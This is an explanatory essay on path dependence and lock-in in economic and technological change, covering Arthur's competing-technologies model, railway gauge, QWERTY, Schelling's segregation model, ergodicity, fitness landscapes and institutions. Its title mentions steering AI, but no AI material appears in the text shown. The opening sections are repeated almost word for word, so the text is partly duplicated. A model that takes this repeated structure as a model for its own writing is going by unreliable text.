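# Path dependence and lock-in in economic and technological change, and how far the course of AI can be steered

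## What path dependence and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on the events along the way, and not only on present conditions. Lock-in occurs when a process reaches a state and stays there unless an outside shock or a costly joint effort dislodges it. Economists developed both ideas in the 1980s, largely to explain why one technology comes to dominate a market and its rivals disappear. Political scientists and organisation researchers have since adopted them.

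In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars all arrive at about the same time. Drivers may keep to the left or the right, and nobody has a prior preference. At first, some choose each side. But the more drivers keep to one side, the more reason the next driver has to do the same, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. Something as minor as a dog running into the road might have determined which side won. Nobody could have forecast the winner, even with full knowledge of the drivers' preferences, and if the left won, it would be a mistake to explain this by saying that the left was better. Once everyone keeps to the same side, small incentives for individual drivers to switch would achieve nothing.

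### Terms

Driving on the left and driving on the right are rival standards with *increasing returns to adoption*, meaning that each new adopter makes a standard more attractive to the next. On the island, the increasing returns come from a *network effect*, because drivers benefit from using the same side as other drivers. Increasing returns can also come from learning. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had been flown.

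A technology's *installed base* is the users, equipment and skills already committed to it. The *switching cost* is the expense and disruption of moving to another technology, which can be very different for one user acting alone than for a whole group moving together. No driver on the island could reasonably change sides alone, but all of them could change together if they replaced the road signs and accepted some confusion.

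Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a large-scale example of path dependence and lock-in. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had gained his experience. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. It has persisted even though none of the original equipment is still in service, because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in use. Operators of neighbouring lines also want to exchange trains, which is easier with a shared gauge. Spain chose a different gauge, and the estimated cost of converting, 5 billion US dollars, has so far prevented it from switching.

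*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) defines lock-in as a system's entry into a trapping region, the surroundings of a stable equilibrium. The system can escape only if an external force rearranges it or changes the incentives within it. The structure of incentives creates the traps, and small events only determine which one the system falls into. A locked-in state may be the best one available, exactly as good as the others, or one that everybody would have paid to avoid. David (2005) reserved the term "QWERTY-effects", after the typewriter keyboard, for lock-in to an inefficient result.

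### Four claims inside "history matters"

Few people deny that history matters, so the phrase is nearly useless without an explanation of how it matters. It can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The mildest sense of path dependence is that time is irreversible. In *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, Carolina Castaldi and Giovanni Dosi give the example that a cow can be turned into steaks, but steaks can't be turned back into a cow. Nearly everything in economic life is irreversible in this sense, but different histories may still lead to the same outcome, just as every log fire ends in ash even though burning a log can't be undone.

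A stronger claim is that starting conditions matter. In a process that follows a fixed rule, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, a steady state is a value $x^*$ for which $x^* = f(x^*)$. If $f$ is curved, there may be several steady states. Because nothing unforeseen can happen under a fixed rule, the starting point alone determines which one the process approaches.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence, have likened it to chaos, an extreme form of sensitivity to starting conditions in which arbitrarily small differences grow into large ones. Paul David objected that the comparison replaces a theory about probabilities with a deterministic one, and I think his objection is hard to fault as a matter of definition.

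## What path dependence and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on the events along the way, not only on present conditions. Lock-in occurs when a process reaches a state and stays there unless an outside shock or a difficult joint effort dislodges it. Economists developed both ideas in the 1980s, largely to explain why one technology wins a market and its rivals disappear. Political scientists and organisational researchers have since adopted them.

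An example from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) illustrates most of what path dependence and lock-in mean. Cars arrive on an imaginary island at about the same time, and their drivers may keep to the left or the right, with no prior preference. At first some choose each side. But the more drivers keep to one side, the more reason the next driver has to do the same, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it. An event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might have decided which side won. Nobody could have predicted the winner, even with full knowledge of the drivers' preferences, and it would be wrong to conclude afterwards that the winning side won because it was better. Once everyone keeps to the same side, offering individual drivers small inducements to switch would achieve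 nothing.

### The terms

Driving on the left and driving on the right are rival standards with *increasing returns to adoption*, which means that each new adopter makes a standard more attractive to the next. On the island, the returns come from a *network effect*, because drivers benefit from driving on the same side as everyone else. Increasing returns can also come from learning. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had spent time in the air.

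The users, equipment and skills already committed to a technology are its *installed base*. The *switching cost* is the expense and disruption that a user, or a whole group, faces in moving to another technology. It can differ enormously between an individual and the group. A lone driver on the island cannot reasonably change sides of the road, but all the drivers could change together with new road signs and some confusion.

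Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a large-scale example of path dependence and lock-in. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the primitive coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had gained his experience. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still running. Railway companies also want to exchange trains with neighbouring lines. Spain has a different gauge, and the estimated cost of converting it, 5 billion US dollars, has been enough to prevent the change.

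In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, Paul David (2000) defines lock-in as a system's entry into a trapping region, the area around a stable equilibrium. The system can escape only if an external force rearranges it or changes the relationships inside it. The structure of incentives creates the traps, and small events only determine which one the system enters. A locked-in state may be the best one available, exactly as good as the others, or one that everybody would have paid to avoid. Casual use of the term tends to blur both points. David (2005) later used a separate name, "QWERTY-effects", after the typewriter keyboard, for lock-in to an inefficient result.

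### Four claims inside "history matters"

Almost everyone agrees that history matters, so the phrase is nearly useless unless the writer explains how. It can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The mildest sense of path dependence is that time is irreversible. Carolina Castaldi and Giovanni Dosi's *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty* gives the example that a cow can be turned into many steaks, but no number of steaks can be turned back into a cow. Nearly everything in economic life is irreversible in this sense, but that leaves open whether different histories lead to different outcomes. An irreversible process can still end the same way every time, as a log fire always ends in ash.

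The claim that starting conditions matter is stronger. Take a process that follows a fixed rule, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, and call $x^*$ a steady state if $x^* = f(x^*)$. If $f$ is curved, there may be several steady states, and the starting point alone determines which one the process approaches, because nothing unforeseen can happen on the way. Chaos is the extreme version, in which arbitrarily small differences at the start grow into large ones.

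The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, critics of the path dependence literature, have likened path dependence to chaos. David objected that this comparison treats a probabilistic theory as deterministic. The political scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, makes the same distinction with an example from the common law. Early rulings influence later ones, but courts sometimes overturn precedents, so early cases make some outcomes more likely without determining them.

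Starting conditions can be a poor guide to later growth. Castaldi and Dosi point to Korea, which in the late 1940s had schooling and capital per head comparable to the poorest countries in the world, behind India and far behind Argentina. A forecast based on those figures would have been badly wrong about the next half-century. This is evidence against a simple theory that starting conditions determine growth, but it does not yet establish path dependence, since Korea may have differed in some lasting way that the figures did not measure.

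Page also describes *outcome dependence*, in which the outcome in a given period depends on earlier outcomes or on the date. His example is the settlement of the American West. Which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in 1849, 1850 and 1851, and therefore on the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. But even without the gold, people would probably have moved from Ohio to California eventually.

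The last claim is that the long-run probabilities depend on the sequence. Page calls this *equilibrium dependence*, where "equilibrium" means the long-run distribution over outcomes, which may include cycles as well as a resting point. This is path dependence in the strict sense. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but outcome dependence does not imply equilibrium dependence. Many loose arguments overlook this difference, as when a historian shows that one decade shaped the next and concludes that it shaped the century.

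Castaldi and Dosi quote David's own scale, which has three grades. *Weak history* means only that time runs in one direction. *Moderate to mild history* means that moving between states is also costly and takes time, so that a family's size, a firm's capital stock or a person's education has to be built up step by step. *Strong history* applies only to systems that meet the conditions for path dependence. People most easily mistake the middle grade for the strong one. For example, a factory that keeps obsolete machines because it has already paid for them is constrained by its past, but only until the machines wear out.

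### Ergodicity, with two states

A mathematical property called ergodicity separates moderate history from strong history. A random process is *ergodic* if its long-run probabilities do not depend on where it started or what happened early on.

Suppose a town uses standard A or standard B, and each year it may change over. From A it moves to B with probability $p$, and from B to A with probability $q$. Let $a_t$ be the probability that it uses A in year $t$. Then

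$$a_{t+1} = (1-p)\,a_t + q\,(1-a_t),$$

and, as long as $p$ and $q$ are not both zero, the solution is

$$a_t = \frac{q}{p+q} + (1-p-q)^t\left(a_0 - \frac{q}{p+q}\right).$$

The starting point $a_0$ appears only in the second term, which shrinks by 30% a year when $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$. The chance that a town uses A after ten years is 68% if it began with A and 65% if it began with B. Both probabilities approach two-thirds over time, so the process is ergodic and has no equilibrium dependence. It does have outcome dependence, because next year's standard depends heavily on this year's. A town has a 90% chance of using A next year if it uses A now, and a 20% chance if it uses B.

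If $p$ and $q$ are zero, each standard is an *absorbing state*, one that the process never leaves, so a town keeps whichever standard it started with. Now suppose that every town instead begins undecided, and that each year an undecided town has a 10% chance of settling on A for good, a 10% chance of settling on B for good, and an 80% chance of waiting another year. Although all the towns start alike, half end up with A and half with B, and the difference depends entirely on what happened in the year each one settled. This process shows both path dependence and lock-in.

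Lock-in can also occur without path dependence. If towns can move from B to A but never back, every town ends up locked in to A whatever its history. David calls such a system "pre-destined".

Suppose instead that $p$ and $q$ are both 0.001, so that a town changes standard about once in a thousand years. The process is ergodic, and in the long run each standard has a 50% chance of being in use. But after a century, a town that began with A still has a 91% chance of using it, and the gap in that probability between towns that began with A and towns that began with B takes almost 350 years to halve. Page warns that when convergence takes too long, the equilibrium becomes a meaningless prediction. For most decisions about technology, then, how quickly a standard can be escaped deserves more attention than whether it can be escaped at all.

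David used these terms to define path dependence in two ways. Under the negative definition, processes that are non-ergodic, and so cannot shake free of their history, yield path-dependent outcomes. Under the positive definition, a path-dependent process is one whose long-run distribution evolves as a function of the process's own history. The positive definition is broader and explicitly includes branching processes such as biological evolution, where the odds of each further step depend on the sequence of steps so far. The negative definition shows that a process can be path dependent even if its rule of change has no memory. The undecided town's chances each year depend only on its present state, yet its final standard is path dependent.

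By a standard theorem, a process has a single long-run distribution if it has finitely many states, its rules stay fixed, and it can get from any state to any other by some route, however unlikely. Page argues that anyone who claims history matters in the long run therefore has to say which of these conditions fails. Showing that a route is missing is harder than it sounds, because one has to rule out every indirect route back.

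He also sorts processes by how much of the past they depend on. In a state-dependent process, the next outcome depends only on a finite list of present conditions. In what he calls a "phat-dependent" process (an anagram of "path"), it depends on which past events occurred but not on their order. He keeps "path-dependent" for cases where the order can matter too. A jury vote taken in turn is phat-dependent if each juror considers only how many earlier votes were for guilt and for innocence, and path-dependent if jurors also consider who spoke first. On this usage, the simplest urn models, in which each draw of a coloured ball changes the odds of the next draw, are only phat-dependent. David's definitions do not require order to matter, and they count such a process as path dependent whenever different histories lead to different long-run shares. The two usages differ only in their labels,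 but the distinction matters for testing because counts of past events and records of their order require different statistical models.

### Where the ideas came from

The puzzle predates the terms "path dependence" and "lock-in". In his *Principles*, the economist Alfred Marshall considered several firms whose costs all fall as they grow. He could show that one of them would end up with the market, but he could say only that it would be the one that first got a good start. In 1983, Arthur addressed this by modeling the small events as random arrivals of customers and following the market step by step. He wrote the paper at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. According to IIASA, it took six years and 14 rewrites before *The Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

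David was an economic historian who also drew on an older literature on machines and infrastructure whose parts have to fit together. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Arthur credited David with recognizing as early as 1975 that ergodicity was useful for economic history.

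Dosi's 1982 article dealt with inventors more than buyers. A *technological paradigm* is a shared way of defining and solving a set of technical problems, and a *trajectory* is the line of improvement within it. Engineers working within a paradigm get better at what they already do, so the past narrows what anyone tries to invent well before customers choose between finished products. Economic and institutional conditions help select the paradigm, and small chance events may too.

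Castaldi and Dosi brought these strands together in an essay that circulated as a working paper in 2003 and appeared as a book chapter in 2006. They assume that history matters and ask when and how. They ask whether outcomes depend only on initial conditions or whether later events also have irreversible effects, how inherited structures limit the paths still open, and what, if anything, frees a system from its past. They say the main obstacle to answering these questions is that social scientists usually observe only one of the histories that could have happened.

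Under their very broad working definition, a process is path dependent if its current state depends on its previous states, back to the initial conditions. Almost any economic process qualifies, including the ergodic town with its 30% annual fading, so the stricter distinctions are still needed to tell different kinds of process apart. They also argue that lock-ins are seldom absolute, because the same events that close some opportunities open others, and that new technological paradigms are a major source of these openings.

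### The order of the questions

A person judging a particular technology has to answer six questions in order, because each answer limits which questions make sense next.

1. What ties today's choices to earlier ones? Without some such tie, popularity and age prove nothing.
2. Does that tie produce lock-in, or can rivals share the market, or take it back?
3. Would a different history have ended differently? A technology that would have won every time may be entrenched, but it does not owe its victory to the path.
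4. Is the result worse than an alternative, and could anyone have avoided it at acceptable cost with the knowledge of the time?
5. What could get the system out?
6. When should anyone intervene, and how hard?

A visible flaw in a dominant technology is relevant to the fourth question, but it does not answer the first three. The same six questions apply to artificial intelligence, but answering them first requires some theory.

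## Finding what ties later choices to earlier ones

An earlier choice ties a later one if it changes the later choice's cost, its payoff, or the options people still consider. Castaldi and Dosi list about ten mechanisms that can do this, ranging from one person's memory to a country's laws. Several usually operate at once, and each leaves different evidence. For instance, unit costs may fall because of bigger plants or longer practice, but only longer practice depends directly on the past.

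### People and their neighbours

Anyone who makes decisions in sequence, or without full information, brings beliefs from earlier decisions into later ones. Even a perfectly rational person who updates by the rules of probability does this. The effect is stronger in people who also revise their whole picture of how the world works, because two of them can read the same news differently. If people with the same options and prices choose differently, and their experience accounts for the difference, then learning probably links their later choices to their earlier ones.

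But learning can also erase an early difference. If two farmers start with opposite opinions of a new seed and both watch the same trial plots every year, their opinions should grow closer. If the sceptic never plants the seed and never sees anyone else's crop, nothing will change the sceptic's mind. An early choice strongly influences later ones when it cuts off evidence about the alternatives. Firms face the same problem when they divide their effort between refining what they already know and searching for something better.

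People also respond to each other. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) represented two kinds of people by 70 stars and zeros in a random line. In the model, everyone wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind, and anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand. At the start, 26 were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone was content, but they now lived in six solid blocks averaging about 12 members, and 81.5% of neighbours were alike. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

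Schelling repeated the exercise with 138 counters on a board of 208 squares. When he moved the dissatisfied counters starting from the upper left corner, he got large solid areas. When he worked outwards from the centre, the same starting position gave a more broken-up pattern, though five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours were stars. The order of moves strongly affected where the clusters formed but had little effect on whether the counters segregated, so anyone claiming path dependence has to specify the outcome.

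Schelling did not claim that this process mattered more than organised discrimination or sorting by income, both of which he left out. He also warned against inferring people's motives from the overall pattern, since mild preferences had produced extreme separation.

People in Schelling's model don't imitate each other. Castaldi and Dosi's example of imitation is the voter model, in which people keep adjusting their vote to match the votes of those around them. On a line or a flat grid, everybody ends up voting for the same party. Real imitation is hard to tell from shared circumstances. Neighbouring farmers, for example, may grow the same crop only because they have the same soil. The best evidence of imitation is when something changes for one farmer first, such as a gift of seed, and the neighbours then follow.

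### Scale, information and practice

*Static increasing returns* are savings that depend on the present size of an operation. In a chemical plant, output grows roughly with the volume of the pipes and tanks, while their cost grows roughly with their surface. If every dimension doubles, surface rises fourfold and volume eightfold. Capital cost $C$ therefore rises with capacity $Q$ as

$$C = kQ^{2/3}, \qquad \frac{C}{Q} = kQ^{-1/3},$$

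where $k$ is a constant, and doubling capacity cuts the capital cost per unit by about 21%. Equipment that comes only in large sizes has a similar effect. Castaldi and Dosi count such returns as a source of path dependence because the production system can settle in more than one state. But a rival who can borrow enough to build a large plant at once has nothing in the past to overcome. For static returns to tie the present to the past, something must also stop newcomers from starting big, such as a shortage of finance or of customers.

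Information takes a lot of work to produce and almost none to reuse. Castaldi and Dosi remark that Pythagoras did all the work of producing his theorem, and that everyone since has only had to learn enough to understand it. A method that somebody has already worked out therefore has an advantage over one that still needs research. Patents or the difficulty of the knowledge can keep it inside one firm, which then stays ahead. If anyone can copy it, the firm's lead shrinks, but the method's lead over untried methods grows.

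In regional clusters, firms benefit from being near each other. Once a few have settled somewhere, skilled workers and suppliers move in and ideas pass between companies, even competitors, which gives the next firm a reason to settle there too. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, quotes the economist Paul Krugman's view that location is the one area of economics where path dependence is "unmistakable". Krugman's examples range from the costume jewellery firms of Providence to the 60 million people of the Northeast Corridor. A cluster beside a natural harbour is weak evidence of path dependence, because the harbour would have attracted firms in almost any history. The evidence is stronger when new firms keep paying high rents to join a cluster whose natural advantages have gone or never existed.

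Technical knowledge accumulates, and earlier advances often make later ones easier. Much of this knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that it exists in people's skills and habits of working together and has not been fully written down, so a competitor with the complete blueprints may still be unable to match the product. One can distinguish the effects of accumulated knowledge from static returns to scale by looking at costs when production falls. If costs were low because of scale, they rise again as soon as the plant runs at half capacity, but if they were low because of practice, they stay low for as long as the skilled people remain.

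Castaldi and Dosi concede that some lines of technology seem to run out of opportunities. They argue that increasing returns usually fade when this happens, which is still far from the decreasing returns that economists traditionally expected, even in farming and mining.

### Paradigms and trajectories

A technological paradigm ties inventors to the past by shaping what they try to build. Dosi's detailed example was silicon-based microelectronics. As a paradigm becomes established, suppliers, university departments and technical societies grow up around it, making its trajectory easier to follow and others harder to start.

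Sales figures cannot show that earlier choices kept an alternative from being built, because buyers never had the chance to choose it. Better evidence comes from research budgets, university curricula, and whether engineers tested other approaches before dismissing them. Even if this evidence shows that research was narrow, it does not prove that a neglected approach would have worked.

### Searching among traits that depend on each other

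A *fitness landscape* is a map from combinations of traits to performance. Biologists devised such maps for organisms, and economists use them for products and firms. If each trait contributes to performance independently, the landscape has a single peak, and anyone who keeps making improvements will reach it from any starting point. If the value of one trait depends on another, the landscape may have several *local peaks*, which are combinations that no single change improves.

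Suppose a factory can keep its old machines (0) or buy new ones (1), and can keep its old layout (0) or adopt a new one (1). Its performance is:

| | Old layout (0) | New layout (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old machines (0)** | 5 | 4 |
| **New machines (1)** | 3 | 8 |

A manager who starts at (0,0) and tries one change at a time finds that new machines alone reduce performance from 5 to 3 and a new layout alone reduces it to 4, so the factory stays as it is. A manager who makes both changes together raises performance to 8. Both managers judge their trials correctly, but the first never tries the two changes together.

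A factory that starts at (1,0), with a performance of 3, could improve by going back to its old machines or by adopting the new layout. If the manager keeps the first change that improves performance, whether the factory ends at 5 or 8 depends on which change is tried first.

Writing the machines as $a$ and the layout as $b$, the table is

$$F(a,b) = 5 - 2a - b + 6ab.$$

The last term is the interaction. Without it, (1,1) would score 2, and with a coefficient of 1 it would score 3. In both cases (0,0) would be the only peak. A second peak appears only when the coefficient exceeds 2, because (1,1) then beats the neighbouring score of 4. Castaldi and Dosi write as if any such interaction makes a landscape multi-peaked, but in this table only a fairly strong one does. The sign to look for is therefore a change whose parts each make things worse when tried alone but make things better when adopted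 together.

The advice to change everything together is easy to follow with two traits. With twenty traits of two options each, there are 20 single changes to try, 190 pairs of changes, and more than a million possible combinations. The biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin, in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes* (1987), worked out how many local peaks such landscapes have and how long a searcher climbs before getting stuck on one. They also studied searchers who can jump by changing several traits at once. Daniel Levinthal applied the idea to companies in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his model, when the landscape has several peaks, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting point influences which peak the firm finds.

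### Company routines

Companies store much of their knowledge in *routines*, the procedures that staff follow without working them out afresh. Managers often can't tell which routines caused a success. A product may fail because research delivered a poor design or because production spoiled a good one, and the sales figures may arrive long after both. It is therefore reasonable for managers to repeat whatever they were doing when things went well, whether or not it helped.

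Castaldi, Dosi and Paraskevopoulou, in *Path dependence in technologies and organizations*, describe the danger as a competence trap, in which a firm keeps interpreting its market and acting in the old way after the market has changed. The evidence for a trap would be a routine that survives changes of staff and customers, and managers who explain away the bad results. If managers dropped the routine after one poor year, that would show it was only a habit.

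### Institutions as carriers of history

Institutions include laws, organisations and informal conventions. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives three reasons why they preserve so much of the past. The simplest is shared expectations. Friends who lose each other in town and can't communicate will probably go to wherever they met last time, whatever their original reason for choosing that place. Each success makes the same choice more obvious next time. David thinks the handshake may have begun as proof that a stranger held no weapon, and people kept shaking hands long after they stopped needing that proof.

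His second reason concerns the codes that organisations use to pass on information, such as job titles, reporting formats and technical shorthand. Learning a code is an investment that nobody can recover by selling it. Because founders choose codes that suit their time, competing firms founded in different decades may go on using different ones. Unlike machines, codes tend to work better the more people use them.

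David also points out that rules interlock. An organisation that recruits by family or birthplace will find it hard to promote people on merit, so changing one rule means disturbing others. New rules have to fit those already in force, so early decisions can shape later ones even after their original purpose has gone. The US Federal Reserve has 12 regional banks partly because the national banks and clearing houses of the main financial centres influenced the original law of 1913.

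Some legal scholars have argued that common law escapes this problem because people harmed by inefficient rulings keep going to court until judges overturn those rulings. David replies that parties who expect many similar cases will spend heavily to win the early ones and secure a favourable precedent. He adds that a new legal principle has to account for a large body of earlier decisions. His reply shows why efficient rulings aren't guaranteed, but not how often courts correct inefficient ones.

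He thinks institutions are generally less adaptable than technologies but more liable to sudden collapse. When an organisation collapses, its tacit knowledge may disappear with it, and later generations have to reinvent its methods.

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to self-reinforcement. Joining a new party makes sense only if enough others will join, so each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. Laws bind people who dislike them, whereas a worker with a bad boss can look for another job. Political results are also hard to interpret, so mistaken beliefs can survive. People who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, which has no close equivalent in the competition between keyboard designs. He argues that reversal is harder in politics than in markets because political institutions have few direct competitors, politicians have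 short time horizons, and many constitutions are designed to make change difficult.

Evidence of path dependence should include the feedback that ties later choices to earlier ones. If a group won office narrowly, changed the voting rules and then won more easily, a researcher can trace each step. A long run of victories alone could reflect popular policies instead.

Pierson restricts "path dependence" to processes with increasing returns. This definition makes for clear arguments, but an inventory based on it would be too short, because Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence and that constraints can also produce it. He discusses the political scientist Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but let them add benefits, so firms competing for scarce workers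 offered health insurance. Workers and unions came to expect it, and a health-care system grew up that served employers. The growing appeal of employers' plans explains only part of this history, since the wage controls also ruled out raises and the system that followed made individual plans less attractive.

### David's three conditions

David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard contains a quicker test than going through the whole inventory. He identified three features of typewriting that locked in QWERTY after touch typing arrived in the late 1880s.

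- **Technical interrelatedness.** The parts of a system have to fit together. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its keyboard.
- **Economies of scale.** The system became cheaper to use as it spread. Each QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each trained typist gave offices more reason to buy one.
- **Near-irreversible investment.** Typists could not cheaply relearn their skill, and employers had little reason to pay for retraining that a typist could take to another job.

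These conditions magnified a small lead. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

Puffert explains how irreversible investment, interrelatedness and scale economies combine to discourage switching. Irreversible investment makes switching expensive. The other two make gradual switching impractical, because the first users to leave lose the benefits of compatibility, and rapid switching difficult, because many people have to coordinate. These conditions apply only weakly to a carpenter's hammer, whose owner can replace it with a better one without coordinating with anyone.

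If all three conditions hold, there is very probably a tie worth investigating, but there may still be a tie if one is missing. Arthur's island drivers, for example, had no expensive equipment to replace, but none of them could safely change sides of the road alone.

### Flexible people in rigid systems

The typewriter also shows why each level needs separate attention. By the 1890s newer mechanisms had removed the technical reason for QWERTY and manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive. Makers of rival machines therefore adapted to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option. The manufacturers' flexibility thus helped entrench QWERTY. Someone who studied only the manufacturers would have concluded that the industry was free to abandon it.

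Conversely, an industry's starting point can lose most of its influence even if no firm ever abandons the technology it was founded with. Suppose 10% of firms close each year and their replacements choose whatever technology is best at the time. Only 35% of the original firms remain after ten years, and only 4% after thirty.

Totals for many people or firms can also look history-dependent even when each one follows fixed, simple rules, according to work cited by Castaldi and Dosi. An industry's slow-moving output figures are therefore weak evidence of what ties any firm in it to the past, and identifying the mechanism requires evidence about the firms themselves.

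### Why persistence is not enough

The most common error at this stage is to conclude that something is path dependent because it has lasted. The simplest alternative explanation is durable equipment, which Puffert calls the "most trivial" form of path dependence. Suppose an old machine costs 60 a year to run, while a better one costs 40 a year to run and 30 a year to buy. The owner should keep the old machine, since 60 is less than 70. But when it wears out, replacing it with the same kind, also at 30 a year to buy, would cost 90 a year in all, so the owner will choose the better one.

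A practice may also last because the reasons for it have lasted. Pierson reports research by the political scientist Theda Skocpol on voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the American population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and 10 were still above it at the time of her study. Pierson treats this as strong evidence of self-reinforcement, but an association could also have lasted because it met a need that persisted. Stronger evidence would be that members stayed because other people were members, or that newer associations offering the same things failed because the old ones were already established.

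New users are often the most informative people to study because they have no old equipment or skills to protect. If they still choose the established technology, their own past investment can't be the reason, but they might choose it because it is better or because they need to be compatible with existing users. Comparing new users who need that compatibility with new users who don't helps separate these two explanations. If those who don't need it regularly choose something else, compatibility is probably what ties the others to the established technology.

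## Working out whether the feedback leads to lock-in

Earlier choices can influence later ones without causing lock-in. Feedback can lead one technology to take the whole market, leave two technologies sharing it indefinitely, or be too weak to change what anybody buys. The result depends mainly on how strong the feedback is compared with the differences among buyers, and a few simple models make that comparison exact.

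### Arthur's two kinds of buyer

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out the standard model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each buys whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. R-buyers naturally prefer A and S-buyers naturally prefer B, but both types also gain from every earlier adoption. If $n_A$ people already have A and $n_B$ have B, the payoffs are:

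| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-buyer** | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| **S-buyer** | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$, while $r$ and $s$ are the gains from each earlier adopter. The small events of history determine the order in which buyers arrive. Arthur imagined an observer who knows everyone's payoffs but not when each machine will wear out. To this observer, the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type.

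Let $d = n_A - n_B$ be A's lead. While $d$ is close to zero, R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B, so the lead goes up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. An S-buyer abandons B when $a_S + s\,n_A > b_S + s\,n_B$, which means

$$d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Suppose each type prefers its favourite by 2, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff. A lead of 20 for A exactly cancels an S-buyer's preference for B. If indifferent buyers stay with their favourite, S-buyers start choosing A when its lead reaches 21. R-buyers already choose A, so every later purchase adds to its lead. Likewise, every buyer chooses B once it leads by 21. The lead is therefore a random walk between two absorbing barriers, and it reaches one of them with probability one.

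How long this takes follows from a short calculation. Let $T(d)$ be the average number of further buyers before lock-in. One buyer arrives, and the lead then moves up or down with equal chances, so

$$T(d) = 1 + \tfrac12 T(d+1) + \tfrac12 T(d-1), \qquad T(21) = T(-21) = 0.$$

The solution is $T(d) = 21^2 - d^2$, which gives an average of 441 buyers before lock-in from an even start. Half of all histories lock in within about 335 buyers, but about 8% are still undecided after 1,000.

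If A locks in after exactly 441 buyers, it has 231 of them and B has 210. The contest is then over, but shares of 52% and 48% make it look open. A would not reach 95% of the market until there had been 4,200 buyers. Market share is therefore a late sign of lock-in in this model. An earlier sign is that people who would naturally prefer the other technology have started buying the leader.

The barriers also determine the odds. From a lead of $d$, A wins with probability $(21+d)/42$, so a lead of 10 gives it a 74% chance. (The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general formula for equal arrivals with its labels reversed, so A's chance appears to fall as its lead grows.) A technology is more likely to win if its rival's supporters have only a weak preference. If S-buyers preferred B by only 1, A would need a lead of just 11 to lock in,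 and from an even start it would win 21 times in 32.

The odds change much faster when one type of buyer is more common. If 51% of arrivals are R-buyers, A wins about 70% of the time, and at 55% it wins 98.5% of the time. Lock-in is certain in both cases, but at 55% the order of arrival hardly ever changes the winner.

### Four properties

Arthur compared this market with one in which adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric schemes use up the best dam sites. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, and in his symmetrical model each technology ends up with half the market. That outcome is efficient, flexible, predictable and ergodic, and none of these properties is guaranteed under increasing returns.

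The result may be *inefficient* even if every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose all buyers are alike, and that A is worth $10 + 0.1n$ to the next buyer once $n$ people have adopted it, while B is worth $8 + 0.3n$ once $n$ people have adopted it. The first buyer compares 10 with 8 and chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B never gets its first adopter. After 50 purchases A is worth 15 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 23 if those 50 people had bought it instead. Chance plays no part in this example. The inefficiency arises because nobody has a reason to accept B's lower value early on so that it can improve.

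Arthur used *inflexible* to mean that a small permanent change in one technology's payoff may have no effect on later choices. A hundred purchases after A locks in, an S-buyer is 10.1 better off with A than with B, so any smaller subsidy for B would be wasted. This is one reason timing matters. But inflexibility alone doesn't prove increasing returns. If adoption had no effect on payoffs, R-buyers would still prefer A by 2, and a subsidy of 1 for B would not change their choice either.

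The outcome is *unpredictable*, meaning that no forecast of A's eventual share made in advance is sure to get closer to the truth as the market grows. A forecast of 50%, for example, will end up wrong by 50 points whichever technology wins. The observer still knows that one technology will take over and can calculate each one's chances. The process is also *non-ergodic*, because different orders of arrival lead to different final shares.

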